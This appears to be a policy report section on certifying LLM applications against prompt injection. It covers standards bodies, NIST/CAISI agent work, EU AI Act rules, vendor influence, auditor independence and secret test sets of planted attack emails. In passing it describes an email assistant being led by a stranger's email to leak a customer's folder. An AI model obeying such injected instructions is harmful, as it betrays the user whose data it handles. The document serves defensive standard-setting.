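Companies that passed an assessment have still suffered breaches. Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for merchants, passed one in April 2008. In January 2009 it disclosed that attackers had stolen card data from its network, and prosecutors later estimated that they took about 130 million card numbers. The attackers had started with SQL injection, a well-known type of attack by then. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, about two months before attackers began taking the details of 40 million cards.

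Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies after the breach, and a Visa executive said in 2009 that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. That may be true, since a company can pass an assessment and later neglect a control. But judging compliance after a breach also makes the standard very hard to fault, because investigators who know how the attackers got in can usually find some requirement that the company was breaking. Anyone judging a standard for LLM applications should count the breach of a certified product against the certificate, whatever investigators find afterwards.

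The card scheme works as well as it does because the enforcers lose money when merchants are insecure. The merchant pays the assessor and mainly wants a pass, though liability after a breach gives it some reason to want actual security. LLM applications have no equivalent of the card companies. If the email assistant leaks a folder, the customer bears most of the loss, and the supplier may owe nothing unless the contract says so. A bank could insist on such a contract, but a small recruitment firm probably lacks the bargaining power.

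### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Speed | Openness | Funding | Independence | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Revises its lists every year or two | Free documents, open to volunteers | Includes security vendors' sponsorship | Many contributors work for vendors | Worldwide, with no official status |
| MLCommons | Draft in 2025, with v1.0 overdue | Open working groups, secret attacks | Member companies | Members include model developers | Partners in Singapore |
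| ETSI | Months for a specification, longer for a European Standard | Free documents, written by members | Mostly members' fees | National bodies vote on European Standards | Europe, with influence elsewhere |
| ISO/IEC | Four years for its AI security guidance | Paid documents, experts join through national bodies | Sales and members' fees | National bodies vote | Worldwide |
| NIST and CAISI | Months for drafts, often late | Free documents, public comments | US government | Free of vendors' money, but not of politics | US, with influence elsewhere |
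| FAR.AI | Tests new models within weeks | Publishes its methods and results | Largely grants and donations | Vendors have no vote | Any model it can reach |

No candidate suits all four jobs. ETSI or ISO/IEC could write the lasting requirements, drawing on OWASP's more detailed list, while a laboratory working at FAR.AI's pace could keep the attacks current. MLCommons has an advantage in language coverage because its Singaporean partners are helping it develop a Chinese-language assessment. It also invites outsiders to submit new jailbreaks for future versions. This takes little effort and keeps the test current, but a developer that submits an attack has already seen part of the test.

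Formal agreement on an international standard can take years. A committee began work on ISO/IEC 27090, the international guidance on security threats to AI systems, in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and ISO and IEC published it in October 2026. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* attributes such delays to the effort of aligning everyone involved and producing something generally acceptable. That broad agreement is also the reason to want an ISO standard, because it lets a supplier cite one document in many countries.

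The finished ISO/IEC 27090 standard covers at least a dozen threats, including prompt injection. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, it has about a page on each, describing the attack, its possible consequences, and ways to detect and reduce it. It largely leaves out accidents and insiders. Because it gives guidance rather than requirements, an assessor can't certify an email assistant against it. The price is a smaller obstacle. DIN, Germany's standards body, sold the final draft, *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026), from €233.60, which a supplier can easily afford but an unpaid researcher might not be able to.

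### CAISI's work on agents

The White House can change CAISI's priorities, although vendors can't sponsor it. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and, MeriTalk reports, has pushed NIST to move from evaluating existential risks to developing security practices and measurements. In autumn 2026, after the order replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in federal documents, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

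In January 2026, CAISI published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), with responses due by 9 March. CAISI asked how to assess a particular agent, how to patch one, and what model developers should tell the companies that build on their models. The request covered agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, but not chatbots or systems that retrieve documents without acting on their own. The email assistant is therefore in scope, but the CV-scoring system probably isn't if it only returns a number.

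CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency will write voluntary guidelines to inform standards that industry develops, support open protocols for connecting agents, and research agents' identity and security. It also plans security evaluations that consumers could use to compare products, for example when choosing between two email assistants.

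*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reviewed more than 80 substantive responses to the January request. Respondents most often wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks to agents rather than create a new one. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others wanted at least one deterministic control outside the model, as David C does. Trade associations asked for guidance to stay voluntary. CAISI's own review, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), found wide agreement that security concerns were holding back the use of agents. Respondents wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information, and promote standards.

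The most concrete result so far is a set of ten principles for managing agents' identities and access. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set them out on 27 October, after a concept paper drew more than 600 responses, and Biometric Update describes them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal and temporary access. Rules separate from the agent's own decisions should determine what it may do. These principles would limit the damage from the stranger's email, but NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. The practice guide that would show companies how to apply them has not yet been published.

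CAISI also tests models itself. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards so that testers can measure what the model could do for an attacker. These evaluations serve national security. So does *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), a draft CAISI released for comment on 24 November, which covers how to measure how much AI adds to what a person could do without it. But measuring a model's usefulness to a criminal does not establish whether the email assistant will forward a customer's files.

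### What would give the standard force

A standard can become compulsory in practice without a law. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a published NIST standard as a measure of reasonable care in negligence cases, and federal buyers and insurers to adopt it. A supplier that had ignored the standard would then have trouble defending itself if its assistant leaked a folder.

The European Union has a more direct route, because Article 15 of its AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so it covers the recruiter's CV-scoring system. The Act usually doesn't cover an ordinary office email assistant, though the EU's separate Cyber Resilience Act may apply if customers install the assistant as software.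 CAISI's request, by contrast, covered the email assistant and probably left out the CV system.

Article 15 doesn't specify how much resistance is enough. The Act leaves such details to harmonised standards. If a supplier follows one that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The supplier may choose another method, but then has to show that it works.

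The draft intended for this role is *prEN 18282*, from CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies that the Commission asked to write the Act's standards. It is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a safeguard achieves a security goal. ETSI's provision on withstanding attacks lacks such criteria. The draft went to national bodies for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date. Its listed publication date is 12 January 2027, and it is not yet harmonised. ETSI's EN 304 223 is also a European Standard, but conforming to it does not create this legal presumption.

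Suppliers have time to wait for prEN 18282. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed its high-risk duties, which for uses such as recruitment now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. If the standard appears on schedule, suppliers will have nearly eleven months to apply it before then.

Even then, no outside assessor has to examine the CV-scoring system before it goes on sale, because the Act lets suppliers of recruitment systems assess themselves. Regulators can investigate later and can fine a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A standard needs clear pass marks even more when suppliers assess themselves than when an independent laboratory does it, because suppliers will be tempted to interpret vague requirements generously.

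American measures mostly apply to the companies that build the largest models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It does not cover a firm that builds an email assistant on someone else's model.

The accord that technology executives signed at the White House in September 2026 has the same gap. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) describes a voluntary commitment to monitor frontier models internally, commission outside assessments and send the results to independent board committees. The outside assessments could help the assistant's supplier choose a model, but they wouldn't cover the assistant's permissions or send function.

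The White House has also set up a Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to make recommendations. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* lists cybersecurity, standards and how AI companies report breaches among the force's subjects. Better breach reports could help insurers and buyers learn which certificates are associated with fewer losses.

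### Vendors who write the rules

Many of the people who know how to attack and defend agents work for companies that sell protection for them, so a standards body that excluded vendors would probably write worse requirements. But these companies also have a commercial interest in what the standard requires. In September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project announced four new sponsors, all of which sell security products. One of the project's board members is a senior executive at the security company Exabeam. In March, OWASP (2026) had welcomed Fujitsu as a sponsor, and Fujitsu said it used the project's work to develop its own scanning products. The project also publishes a directory of AI security products and criteria for choosing a red-teaming vendor.

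Wallsten and Oh Lam think no single firm is likely to capture NIST's work on agents for now, because the market has many layers and none is concentrated enough. They worry more that NIST will choose one technical design, such as one for agents' identities, because every competitor would then have to build to it. The law firm Pillsbury advised financial institutions that taking part in NIST's work might let them shape standards before these influenced procurement and supervision, but small developers can rarely spare the staff to take part.

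Competition between vendors does not protect a standard from an interest they share. Vendors that compete to sell filters would all gain from a requirement to have one. Far fewer would profit from a rule that an email assistant may not write to strangers, since a customer may be able to meet it by changing a setting.

The best remedy is to keep vendors in the discussion but limit their votes. The body could publish each member's employer and cap vendors and model developers together at less than half the votes. It could also define requirements by the result to be achieved, so that a supplier could comply either by removing a permission or by buying a product. Customers and independent researchers would need to fill the other seats, and someone would have to pay them. Five people working a fifth of their time, at a full-time cost of $200,000 each, would cost $200,000 a year. Reaching agreement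 would probably also take longer.

### Assessors paid by the company they assess

An assessor who fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient competitor. Assessors have to decide what a requirement such as "withstand adversarial attacks" means, and even an honest assessor can settle on the reading that keeps the client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit. The factories also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could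 no longer count on a false report.

An LLM standard could copy this arrangement. Suppliers would pay into a fund, possibly in proportion to their revenue so that small firms paid less, and the scheme's administrators would assign the assessors. They would also send new teams to repeat some tests. If an assessment by three teams cost $36,000 and one in ten were repeated, the repeats would add an average of $3,600 per assessment, plus the cost of running the scheme. Suppliers could no longer choose a team that knew their kind of product.

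Attack results depend on who is attacking more than pollution readings depend on who takes them, so an assessor should not lose its accreditation because a repeat test reverses one of its passes. The scheme would have good reason to withdraw accreditation if repeat tests reversed an assessor's passes much more often than those of other assessors.

### Tests that outsiders cannot check

If a test is secret, everyone else has to trust whoever keeps it. NIST already runs a programme of this kind. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that, since July 2026, developers have been able to submit models for testing on data that NIST keeps out of training. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. The same arrangement could suit prompt injection, though it would need a new test set. CAISI has also worked with a private partner. FedScoop's *Scale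 publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a 600-question chemistry test that Scale AI developed with CAISI and kept away from models. Scale also sells data to AI developers, and Meta bought nearly half the company in 2025, so a competitor of Meta might reasonably want someone else to keep a security test.

A government body that maintained the standard wouldn't necessarily be more open. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). The administration later declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

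The standard's maintainer can let outsiders check much of its work without revealing the attacks still in use. Before each round, it could publish a hash of the whole attack set, so that anyone could later confirm it hadn't swapped attacks to favour a product. The hash wouldn't show whether the attacks were any good, so the maintainer should also publish the ones it retires, along with each product's results and the grader's decisions. If it replaced a quarter of 1,000 planted emails each round, outsiders could examine the 250 retired emails for scoring errors and for attacks too clumsy for anyone to try.

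A second laboratory could also rerun the current set under a confidentiality agreement. CAISI is working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. This work might eventually let the second laboratory check results without reading the emails.

Publishing retired attacks helps criminals as well as critics, so the body that maintains the standard should first give suppliers perhaps 90 days to fix any product that failed against those attacks. It would also have to replace the attacks it published. If each new attack email took two hours to write and check, at $150 an hour, 250 of them would cost $75,000 a round.
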